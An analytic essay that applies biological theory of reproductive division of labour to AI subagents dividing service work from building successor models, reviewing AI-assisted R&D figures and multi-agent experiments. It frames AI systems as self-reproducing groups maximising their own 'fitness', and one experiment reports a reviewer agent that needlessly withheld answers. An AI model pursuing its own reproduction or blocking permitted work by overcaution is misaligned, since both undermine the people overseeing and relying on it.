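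The formula W = V × B carries over less neatly, because people can also build the successor, whereas a colony of algae reproduces without such help. If human work adds an amount H to the group's fecundity, fitness becomes V × (B + H). Suppose ten subagents face a linear trade-off, so that V + B = 10. The best B is then (10 − H)/2, which is 5 without human help, 3 if people supply 4 units, and 0 once they supply 10, at which point every subagent should do only service work.

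Most multi-agent systems already divide labor by task. One subagent may plan a program, a second write it and a third test it. If the program is part of the next version of the system, all three are doing successor-building work and none is sterile. If it repairs the current version, all three are doing service work. Dividing tasks this way, like the split among logic functions in Avida, has no bearing on whether different members should handle survival and reproduction.

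### AI systems that help build their successors

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. That codebase includes software that runs the company's products, so the figure mixes work on viability with work on fecundity.

Some individual cases are easier to classify. Claude was doing successor-building work when it investigated a routine upgrade that had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. It traced the fault to one debugging setting in about two hours, instead of the usual two to three days. In April 2026, Claude kept an existing service running by making more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's programming interface to a thousandth of its former rate.

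Also in April 2026, Anthropic published the results of a project in which several Claude agents worked in parallel to study how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents, which proposed their own experiments and shared findings, closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and Anthropic says the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

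By August, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, up from none in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general request, under human supervision. The Associated Press story *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (ABC News, 2026) also cites about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering, none of them fully autonomous. Anthropic reported these numbers about itself in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

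METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. According to Lorica's (2026) summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure and puts AI's share below half, arguing that Anthropic would also have given its faster researchers more computing power.

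Successor-building by AI is therefore real and growing, but we can't tell from these figures whether the same subagents also do service work. Futurism's *Creation Myth* reports OpenAI's account that its developers used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the model's training and manage its deployment. This is slightly more informative because one model did both jobs, though perhaps in separate instances.

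The systems in Huxiu's survey are a better example of a self-reproducing group than a whole company is. They rewrite the software around a model, including its tools and stored memory, and pass the changes on. One system, AIDE², ran without human help for eight days and found seven improvements. Another, ELITE, raised its score on the SWE-bench Pro programming test from 60.0% to 85.6%. Neither changed the underlying model.

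### What could make the curve convex

A subagent has to read its instructions, the relevant code and the records of earlier work before it can do anything useful. If each role takes a fixed amount of preparation, a subagent with two roles has to prepare twice. This resembles the initial cost of reproduction in algae, except that here both roles have such a cost.

The two jobs may also interfere in working memory. A subagent that repairs faults fills its memory with error reports, which take up space and may distract it when it works on the successor's training code. Such interference would make the trade-off convex, as it does for cells.

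Interference can also occur in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Training for one job may make a model worse at another. Giving subagents different roles can reduce interference in working memory, but it does not solve this problem if they all run on the same weights, because each of them carries the same compromise. The developer would have to train a separate model for each role, which would cost much more than assigning roles to subagents that share one model.

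Switching between jobs adds a further loss if the subagent must reload what it had set aside. As in Avida, this loss depends on how often it switches. A subagent could avoid most of the loss by finishing one job before starting the other, but faults in a running service need fixing when they occur. Operators, unlike cells, can store a working memory and restore it later, which limits the loss from each switch to the work of reloading.

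Practice could make returns accelerate too. Developers usually keep a model's weights fixed while it works, so a subagent has to store what it learns in notes or tools. The newsletter Rift Dispatch reports that a persistent file memory helped Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 three times as much as it helped an earlier model, Opus 4.8. That suggests newer models get more out of their own records, but it is thin evidence for specialization because the test didn't compare specialists with generalists.

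Notes are also easy to share, and sharing them removes the convexity. Suppose a subagent's output per unit of effort is proportional to the effort it has already put into a job. Its outputs are then v = e² and b = (1 − e)², the convex curve with α = 2. Two specialists produce V = 1 and B = 1, while two generalists produce only 0.5 of each. If both subagents write to the same notes, each one's productivity depends on the total effort S the group has put into the job, and total output is S² regardless of who did the work. The generalists then also produce V = 1 and B = 1, so specialization gains nothing.

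### What could flatten it

A general-purpose model can do both jobs before anyone assigns it a role. Anthropic sells one underlying model as two products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which differ in their safeguards. When two roles differ only in configuration, a generalist may lose very little by doing both.

Operators can also change a subagent's role by giving it new instructions. Subagents in a system with a varying workload could therefore alternate between jobs, as some cyanobacteria do between day and night. Suppose service work takes 80 of a system's 100 units of capacity by day and 40 by night. If 80 units are permanently assigned to service and 20 to building successors, the system puts 40 units into building successors over the two periods. If the 40 service units that are idle at night also build successors, the total is 80.

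Re-instruction makes it hard to say what counts as one member, because a subagent that receives new instructions and an empty working memory is no different from a new one. Ending 40 service subagents at dusk and starting 40 builders has the same effect as converting the 40 into builders. When starting a subagent takes few resources, there is almost no difference between a generalist that alternates between roles and a succession of short-lived specialists.

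Handoffs favor generalists more clearly. A subagent that maintains the current system learns how that system fails, which helps in building the next one. A generalist can apply that knowledge directly, but a specialist has to write it down for another subagent, which uses some of both budgets and may lose detail.

Diminishing returns look like another cause of concavity, but they matter only under certain conditions. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to

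labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

where labor includes the work of AI systems and compute is the computing power available for research. Doubling labor alone multiplies progress by about 1.46. If each subagent had its own fixed allotment of research compute, one that spent half its effort on the successor would achieve 68% of a full-time builder's output, and with linear returns on service work its trade-off curve would be concave.

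If the subagents share a pool of compute, however, progress depends on their total labor, not on how they divide it. Diminishing returns then change the best number of builders but don't favor generalists. When a share g of the labor goes to the successor and the rest to service, fitness is proportional to (1 − g) × g^0.55. This peaks at g = 0.35, so about a third of the labor should go to the successor, whether specialists or generalists do the work.

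The same distinction limits what one can infer from METR's report. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights the report's finding that no strong diminishing returns have appeared so far. That finding is about a whole company's progress, so a single subagent's curve could still have any shape.

### A budget example

In an example with invented numbers, each subagent has a budget of 100 units, and preparing for each role takes 20. A generalist prepares for both roles and divides the remaining 60 units evenly between service and the successor, so two generalists together supply V = 60 and B = 60. A specialist prepares for one role and has 80 units left, but loses h of them to handoffs, so two specialists, one in each role, supply V = 80 − h and B = 80 − h.

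| Handoff cost h | Output of a specialist | Output of a generalist | W for two specialists | W for two generalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 60 | 6,400 | 3,600 |
| 10 | 70 | 60 | 4,900 | 3,600 |
| 20 | 60 | 60 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 30 | 50 | 60 | 2,500 | 3,600 |

Specialists win only if h is below 20, the price of the second preparation that they avoid.

The size of the budget makes no difference if preparation and handoffs each use a fixed amount of it. But handoff losses probably grow with the amount of work. Suppose specialists lose a tenth of their output to handoffs. With a budget of 100, they still produce more than the generalist, 72 to 60. With a budget of 1,000, they produce less, 882 to 960, because the generalist's second preparation now takes up only a small share of the budget. The two produce the same amount at a budget of 220.

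This suggests that longer jobs could favor generalists. Anthropic estimates that the length of software tasks models can reliably complete alone doubles roughly every four months. If the amount of preparation per job stays constant, it becomes a smaller share of the work with each doubling. But preparation might grow too, since longer jobs may involve more material than one working memory can hold.

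### Copying costs the copied member almost nothing

An algal cell has to stop swimming to reproduce, but a subagent can keep working when an operator copies its files and starts a second instance. If reproduction simply meant copying, one subagent could have both v = 1 and b = 1, and there would be no trade-off, convex or otherwise.

In the model, free copying is the limit of extreme concavity. As the returns exponent α approaches zero, the trade-off curve approaches the top right corner, where both outputs are at their maximum. The fitness of a group of four generalists then approaches 16, while that of a group of two helpers and two reproducers stays at 4.

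If fecundity counts only the work of building a successor, part of this objection goes away, since writing code and running experiments takes effort. But copying still undermines the trade-off, because when a busy service system needs a successor, the operator can start more subagents to build it without taking existing ones off survival work. The theory assumes a group with a fixed number of members, each with limited effort, but in software both the number of members and their total effort can change.

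Copying also means that the number of offspring no longer depends on the effort spent producing them. A germ cell's work produces one daughter colony, but once a successor system exists, operators can run one copy of it or thousands. The number of builders a system needs therefore depends on how much work it takes to build one successor. Similarly, sterile cells were common in the Avida experiments on genome damage because each new group needed only one founder.

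### What would restore a trade-off

Running copies takes computing power, even if making them takes almost no resources. Anthropic observes that carrying out research now takes almost no human time but still uses compute. Compute is also scarce. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports a May 2026 estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that demand for tokens, the small units of text that language models process, was growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them.

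Service and successor-building already draw on the same budget at Anthropic. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Anthropic estimated that work driven by AI itself used only about 12% of its research compute in one week in July (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*).

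A shared compute budget restores a trade-off between service and the successor, but doesn't make it convex. Moving a unit of compute from one to the other takes from the first exactly what it adds to the second. The trade-off is therefore linear, and specialists and generalists do equally well. Even small differences in overhead from preparation, interference and handoffs are then enough to favor one over the other.

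Over longer periods, serving customers and building successors also support each other. Anthropic's compute costs rose to 58% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) notes that paying for compute requires revenue from customers. Better service now can therefore fund more work on successors later, much as worker ants enable a queen to lay more eggs. A trade-off measured over one week could be much weaker over a year.

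Human attention is another resource that copying does not multiply. Anthropic expects review to become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it. A tight limit on review could cancel the specialists' advantage, as a capped resource did in Tverskoi and colleagues' model. In the budget example with no handoff overhead, two specialists produce 160 units of work and two generalists produce 120. If people can review only 120 units, the specialists' extra 40 units are of no use.

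### Roles that designers assign

Cells had to evolve a way to determine which of them would reproduce, but designers can write each subagent's role into its instructions. This can avoid the lack of coordination that rules out some routes to specialization in Cooper and colleagues' models. Designers can also change a role in one step, whereas selection on small mutations might leave a group stuck in a worse arrangement. If the only subagent in a role fails, an operator only has to prepare and start a replacement.

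Because designers have this freedom, existing arrangements are poor evidence about the trade-off curve. A designer may keep subagents from building successors for security or competitive reasons, even if generalists would be more productive.

Anthropic restricted how much customers' copies of Fable 5 could help build new models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the document that accompanied the model, which describes measures to make it less effective at helping to develop advanced language models. The stated aim was to avoid speeding up developers willing to break the company's terms, which did not depend on the copies becoming better at anything else. Anthropic later revised the safeguard so that requests for this kind of help go to an Opus model instead.

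## Experiments comparing specialist and generalist AI agents

Researchers can learn little about the underlying trade-off from the roles that designers assign, but they can give specialists and generalists the same problems and compare the results. Most of these experiments use benchmark tasks, such as mathematics or programming problems. None of the agent teams keeps a system running while building its successor, so the experiments cover only task division of labor.

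The results of these experiments depend on how much computing the specialists and generalists each get. Three agents usually make more calls to a model than one agent, and extra calls tend to improve the answer even without any division of labor. The results also depend on whether the agents are copies of one model with different instructions or models with different weights.

### Roles assigned by instructions

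Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, compared teams with and without roles. Every team had three agents running the same model and was limited to six rounds. In teams with roles, a planner broke the problem down, an executor solved it, and a reviewer decided whether to submit the answer. In teams without roles, all three agents received identical instructions to continue the work and give their current best answer. The researchers tested three open-weight models on up to 1,600 competition mathematics problems, and two of the models on 574 college science problems.

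The role instructions made the agents specialize. On the mathematics problems, all three agents gave their own final answer in at most 12% of first rounds with roles, compared with about 85% or more without roles. But the first answers that teams submitted were no more accurate with roles, and for one model, gpt-oss-120b, they were five percentage points less accurate.

Teams without roles were also better at correcting mistakes. With the model gemma-4, they corrected 61% of wrong first answers in mathematics, compared with 22% for teams with roles, and their final accuracy was 92% against 85%. Yang and colleagues traced much of this gap to the reviewer, which often refused to submit an answer, so the team got less feedback from an evaluator that knew the solution. When the researchers overrode the reviewer and submitted an answer every round, the share of mistakes corrected on a set of 400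 problems rose from 20% to 61%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 55% for teams without roles. The specialists' disadvantage therefore came largely from a rule about who could submit, which is a separate issue from whether one agent can do several jobs well.

A stricter version gave the planner a message format with no field for a final answer. Between 8% and 17% of these runs never finished, because agents kept producing messages that broke the format. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly for any model.

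Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, compared a team of a planner, an executor and a critic with a single agent. Every agent ran the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. An automated search rewrote the agents' instructions, keeping changes that did not lower performance, and used the same total number of model calls for the team as for the single agent. On 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference well within chance. The team made 1.8 times as many calls per task in this test. On a shopping benchmark, the team scored 0.185 and the single agent 0.245, but this difference was not significant either.

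The search improved the executor's instructions but left the planner's and critic's instructions empty. This resembles a population in which specialists fail to evolve. However, each role received only a third of the search budget, so the search may have ended before it found useful instructions for the planner and critic.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single agents with teams given the same number of thinking tokens, the text a model generates while reasoning before it answers. The paper first argues on theoretical grounds that a single agent that makes perfect use of its working memory should do at least as well as a team. An agent derives its messages from what it has read and worked out, so a message cannot contain more information about the answer than the agent's full working memory does. A team can gain only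 if a long or cluttered memory causes the single agent to miss things. In the terms of the previous section, handoffs favor generalists, while interference in working memory favors specialists.

Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that require combining several facts, and compared a single agent with five team designs. One design had two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and this team averaged 36.5%. The single agent was the best system, or statistically tied for best, at every thinking-token budget except the smallest.

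At the smallest budget, 100 tokens, the team with roles averaged 36.3% and the single agent 29.0%. Most of the gap came from Google's Gemini models, for which the requested budget did not reliably control the amount of thinking. A team that made several calls produced more visible thinking than a single agent with the same nominal budget, so this result is weak evidence that specialists do better on short jobs.

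### Extra computing and parallel work

Many reported gains from multi-agent systems come from comparisons with a single answer from a single model. A fairer comparison is with repeated sampling, which means letting the model answer several times and taking the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies using this standard. Where a study reported both comparisons, teams of agents beat a single answer in 123 cases, but in 53 of those they did no better than repeated sampling. Eight of the studies compared teams with repeated sampling or with a single agent on a matched budget. Teams did worse on average in all eight, by about four percentage points across all the comparisons.

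Six of the nine studies in the collection were skeptical audits, so the collection is not a representative sample. It also includes Tran and Kiela's experiment, so it does not independently confirm their result.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi writes that communication could still help when the agents have different information, when an outside check rejects bad changes, or when different models make different mistakes. The first and third cases match a route to specialization from the biological models, in which members differ from the start.

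In a test of the first situation, researchers gave each of five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, only part of the evidence. The team answered 18% of questions correctly after a discussion and 8% when the copies voted without talking. Random guessing would have scored 25%. One copy with all the evidence scored 92.5%, so discussion recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost by dividing the evidence.

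In the research system Anthropic described in June 2025, a lead agent directs subagents that search for information at the same time. According to ZenML's *Building Production Multi Agent Research Systems with Claude*, a team of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research tasks. The account persuaded Willison (2025), who had been skeptical of such systems. But differences in token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, and the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Without results from a single agent given the same token budget, it is unclear how much of the gain came from specialization.

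Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams that had the same limit on total steps. They tested nine models and four team structures on six benchmarks. Teams did best in financial analysis, where a team with a central coordinator scored 63.1% and a single agent 34.9%. Teams did worst in planning how to craft objects in Minecraft, where a team whose agents worked independently scored 17.0% and a single agent 56.8%.

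Records of the agents' work suggest that the contrast arose because several agents could examine different sources at once in financial analysis, whereas each step in the crafting tasks depended on the one before. One crafting team assigned an agent to look up a recipe that was instantly available and another to check an inventory that every agent could see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

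The experiment varied how the agents communicated and did not compare specialists with generalists, so the gain in financial analysis may have come entirely from searching in parallel. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent on benchmarks where the single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models exceed 45% on more benchmarks.

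### Coordination and its failures

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, measured the benefit of parallel work without any specialists. Their teams consisted of one to five identical agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team had to complete 20 programming subtasks. The researchers varied how many of these depended on one another and compared the teams' speed with Amdahl's law, a limit from computer science. If a fraction p of the work can proceed in parallel, s workers can finish it at most

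S = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

times as fast as one. For five agents, the limit is about 3.6 when 90% of the work is parallel, 1.7 when half is, and 1.2 when 20% is.

As the law predicts, teams gained most on the highly parallel tasks. Coordination also had a large effect. When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the median speedup was 1.36. When agents chose their own subtasks, it was 0.88, so the typical team was slower than a single agent. Agents overwrote each other's files and started subtasks before the ones they depended on were complete. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19.

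In the biological models of Cooper and colleagues, a group either has coordination or lacks it. These AI teams could coordinate through messages, but doing so took a lot of time and tokens. Assigning work in advance avoids much of this overhead, but on the highly serial tasks, teams with assigned work still used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent on average, for a speedup of only 1.13. Fixed assignments also made agents wait longer for the slowest team member.

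Larger teams have more to coordinate. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that token use per agent in software development was lowest in teams of about eight agents and rose in larger teams. Total token use kept increasing as teams grew.

Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined more than 1,600 records from seven multi-agent frameworks and identified 14 types of failure, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). These fell into three groups: flaws in a system's design, misunderstandings or conflicts between agents, and inadequate checking of results. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the work found that better role definitions and orchestration were not enough to fix the problems.

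These catalogs help engineers find faults, but they cannot show whether specialization causes more failures than it prevents, because they lack the failure rate of generalists on the same tasks. The later *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot provide a failure rate even for teams.

### Different models in different roles

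The clearest gains come from teams whose members have different weights. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as planner and executor in all 16 combinations, on five benchmarks. It compared each mixed team with the two teams that used only one of its models. A mixed team does well if it lies above the straight line joining those two teams on a graph of accuracy against cost. For example, if one single-model team solves 40% of tasks at $1 each and the other solves 60% at $3 each, a mixed team that costs $2 per task has to solve more than 50%.

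On a software repair benchmark, a team with GPT-5.4 as planner and MiniMax-M2.7 as executor scored 44 percentage points above the line. With the roles reversed, the team scored 8 points below it. A team with Claude Opus 4.6 as planner and GLM-5.1 as executor scored 36 points below its own line. On questions about financial documents, where all four models performed similarly, no combination made much difference.

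Jiang and colleagues also tested teams with three roles on a tool-use benchmark. Teams with the same model in every role solved between 69% and 72% of the tasks. The best mixed team, with a different model in each role, solved 83.8%. Swapping the models in its planner and verifier roles reduced this to 75.3%. The researchers picked the best team after testing several, which probably exaggerates its advantage somewhat, but the gap is large.

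The straight line in this analysis resembles the chord in the biological theory, but it joins two teams on a graph of cost and accuracy, whereas the chord joins the two ends of one member's trade-off between jobs. A mixed team can land above Jiang and colleagues' line simply because one model is relatively better at planning and the other at executing. In Tverskoi and colleagues' model, such differences favor specialists even when every member's trade-off is linear. The results are therefore good evidence for matching different models to suitable roles, but they do not show that identical subagents should specialize.

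Dividing work into roles can also save money by letting a cheaper model do one of them. A small Qwen model acting as both planner and executor answered 28.7% of the financial questions correctly. Replacing only the executor with a larger Qwen model raised this to 60.0%, and replacing the planner as well brought no further gain (57.3%). *Volvox* similarly saves resources by keeping its somatic cells small.

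### Agents that learn their own roles

In the experiments described so far, people or a search program wrote the roles. In *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) instead let pairs of agents learn by trial and error how to share work in *Overcooked*, a game about preparing soup. The agents could each make whole soups, or one could fetch ingredients while the other served. They learned separately, so they could learn to behave differently, and both received the same reward.

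The researchers predicted that agents would specialize when they could not easily work in parallel, for example because a kitchen had only one pot or a narrow passage. They adapted Amdahl's law to estimate how much faster two generalists would be than one. If both agents can do every step at once, the predicted speedup is 2. If half the work takes place where only one agent can be active, the predicted speedup is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/2), or about 1.33.

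Across 3,200 kitchens, specialization fell as the predicted speedup rose, with a correlation of −0.49. In a second experiment with kitchens of equal size, the correlation was −0.67. Most pairs of agents specialized almost completely or hardly at all. In the first experiment, almost half were complete specialists and 22% were complete generalists.

A trade-off that is convex in some kitchens and concave in others could explain this pattern, but so could training that reinforces whichever arrangement a pair finds first. Mieczkowski and colleagues found signs of such a bias. Agents specialized more when the game had more possible situations to learn about, even where generalists would in theory have been faster, possibly because learning one job thoroughly is easier than learning several.

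Specialization also has a different cause here than in the algae. The prediction assumes that agents can switch between steps without penalty, so the benefit of specializing comes from the two agents not obstructing each other. How much an agent can achieve at the pot depends on whether its partner is also there, so no single trade-off curve describes its options.

Subagents could face similar bottlenecks if they share a test server or edit the same files. *Overcooked* suggests that specialists would be useful there. In Tverskoi and colleagues' model, a capped resource removed the specialists' advantage, but that cap limits how much the group can produce, not how many members can work at once.

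### Frontiers between two training goals

Developers who train one model for two goals often plot the results with one goal on each axis. The Pareto frontier consists of the models that no other model equals or beats on both goals. This frontier is AI research's closest equivalent to a trade-off curve. A model trained for one goal corresponds to a specialist, and a model trained for both corresponds to a generalist.

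The most common pair of goals is helpfulness and harmlessness. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) compares a model trained only to be helpful with one trained only to be harmless, and plots models that compromise between the two. Each specialist scored highest on its own goal, and training for harmlessness alone greatly reduced helpfulness. *EvoPref* (2026) used an evolutionary search to find a wider range of compromises. Some models scored above 0.85 for helpfulness and 0.76 for harmlessness, while others scored 0.72 for helpfulness and above 0.95 for harmlessness. The two scores had a correlation of −0.67.

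A negative correlation shows that there is a trade-off but not how it curves. Finding the curvature requires comparing intermediate models with a straight line drawn between the two kinds of model. In *EvoPref*, the midpoint of that line is about 0.79 for helpfulness and 0.86 for harmlessness. Intermediate models that score higher on both would suggest a concave curve.

*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) plots a model's accuracy against how sparingly it uses tools. Each point is a version of the model saved at a different stage of training. A later version may be better at both goals because it has trained for longer, so the points do not represent different ways of dividing the same effort between the two goals.

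Training methods can also hide a convex curve. A common method rewards a weighted sum of the two scores. On the convex curve with α = 2 and equal weights, a generalist with 0.25 of each output gets a reward of 0.25, while either specialist gets 0.5. Training therefore moves toward one end, whatever the weights, and leaves a gap in the middle of the graph. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of test problems, confirms that weighted sums represent such frontiers poorly. It calls them "non-convex" because in this field a convex frontier bulges outward, which biologists would call concave. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the word in the same way and proves that varying the weights recovers an entire outward-bulging frontier, while other shapes need specially designed weights.

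Summary scores do not solve the problem. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) measures frontiers partly by hypervolume. For two goals, this is the area of the graph made up of all points that some model on the frontier matches or beats on both. If both axes run from 0 to 1, a straight frontier has an area of 0.5. But if researchers train only five models, evenly spaced along that line, the measured area is 0.375, which would make a linear trade-off look convex.

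Harmlessness scores have no natural unit, so the curvature of their frontier depends on the scale chosen. For example, if v = e² and b = (1 − e)², taking the square root of both scores turns a convex curve into a straight line. The biological argument applies only to quantities that can be added across members, such as swimming force or the number of daughter colonies.

Even a convex frontier between helpfulness and harmlessness would not be a reason to use a team in which some models specialize in helpfulness and others in harmlessness. The argument for specialists depends on adding up the models' results, and a harmless answer from one model does not make up for a harmful answer that another model gives to a different user.

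### The missing test

None of these experiments measured how the output of two jobs changes as a subagent moves its effort from one to the other. A direct test would start with subagents that have the same weights and token budget. One job could be to repair faults in a running service, and the other to write improvements for its successor. The researchers would count the faults each subagent fixed and the improvements the successor kept. The budget would have to include everything each subagent read and every message it sent.

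The researchers would then assign different shares of the budget to the two jobs, including 0% and 100%. The table shows the sum of the two outputs expected under some possible causes. Each output is a fraction of what a full-time specialist produces, so a sum below 1 lies below the chord.

| Division of effort | Linear returns, no cost of combining jobs | Preparation uses 20% of the budget per job | Jobs interfere (k = 0.5) | Diminishing returns (α = 0.5) |
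|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 75% and 25% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.37 |
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.41 |

The intermediate division of work distinguishes preparation overhead from interference. Preparation overhead reduces output as soon as a subagent takes on a second job, while interference grows as the division becomes more even. An experiment with only specialists and generalists that divide their work evenly could not distinguish the two, because both effects give 0.75.

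Next, the researchers would form groups with the same total budget and compare generalists, specialists with assigned roles, and specialists with random roles. Suppose combining jobs reduces a generalist's output in each job to 0.375 of a specialist's. Four generalists then have a group fitness of (4 × 0.375)², or 2.25. Two specialists in each job have a group fitness of 4, and four specialists with random roles average 3, so even random specialists would beat generalists, though not if the trade-off were linear.

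Comparing the groups with the individual curves would also show how much handoffs reduce output. If specialists with assigned roles scored 3.2 instead of the predicted 4, each job would have lost about a tenth of its output when the subagents had to work together.

*Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) compared four setups: identical generalist language models, generalists with random roles, a mix of generalists and specialists with random roles, and the same mix with roles matched to the models' abilities. It measured how beliefs spread between the models, not how much work they did, but the next experiments could use a similar sequence to separate the effect of instructions from the effect of different weights.

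Counting repairs and improvements would measure only contributions to survival and reproduction. To measure group fitness, the researchers would have to let each group run its service, put the successors it built into operation, and count how many of those successors could also run the service and build successors of their own.
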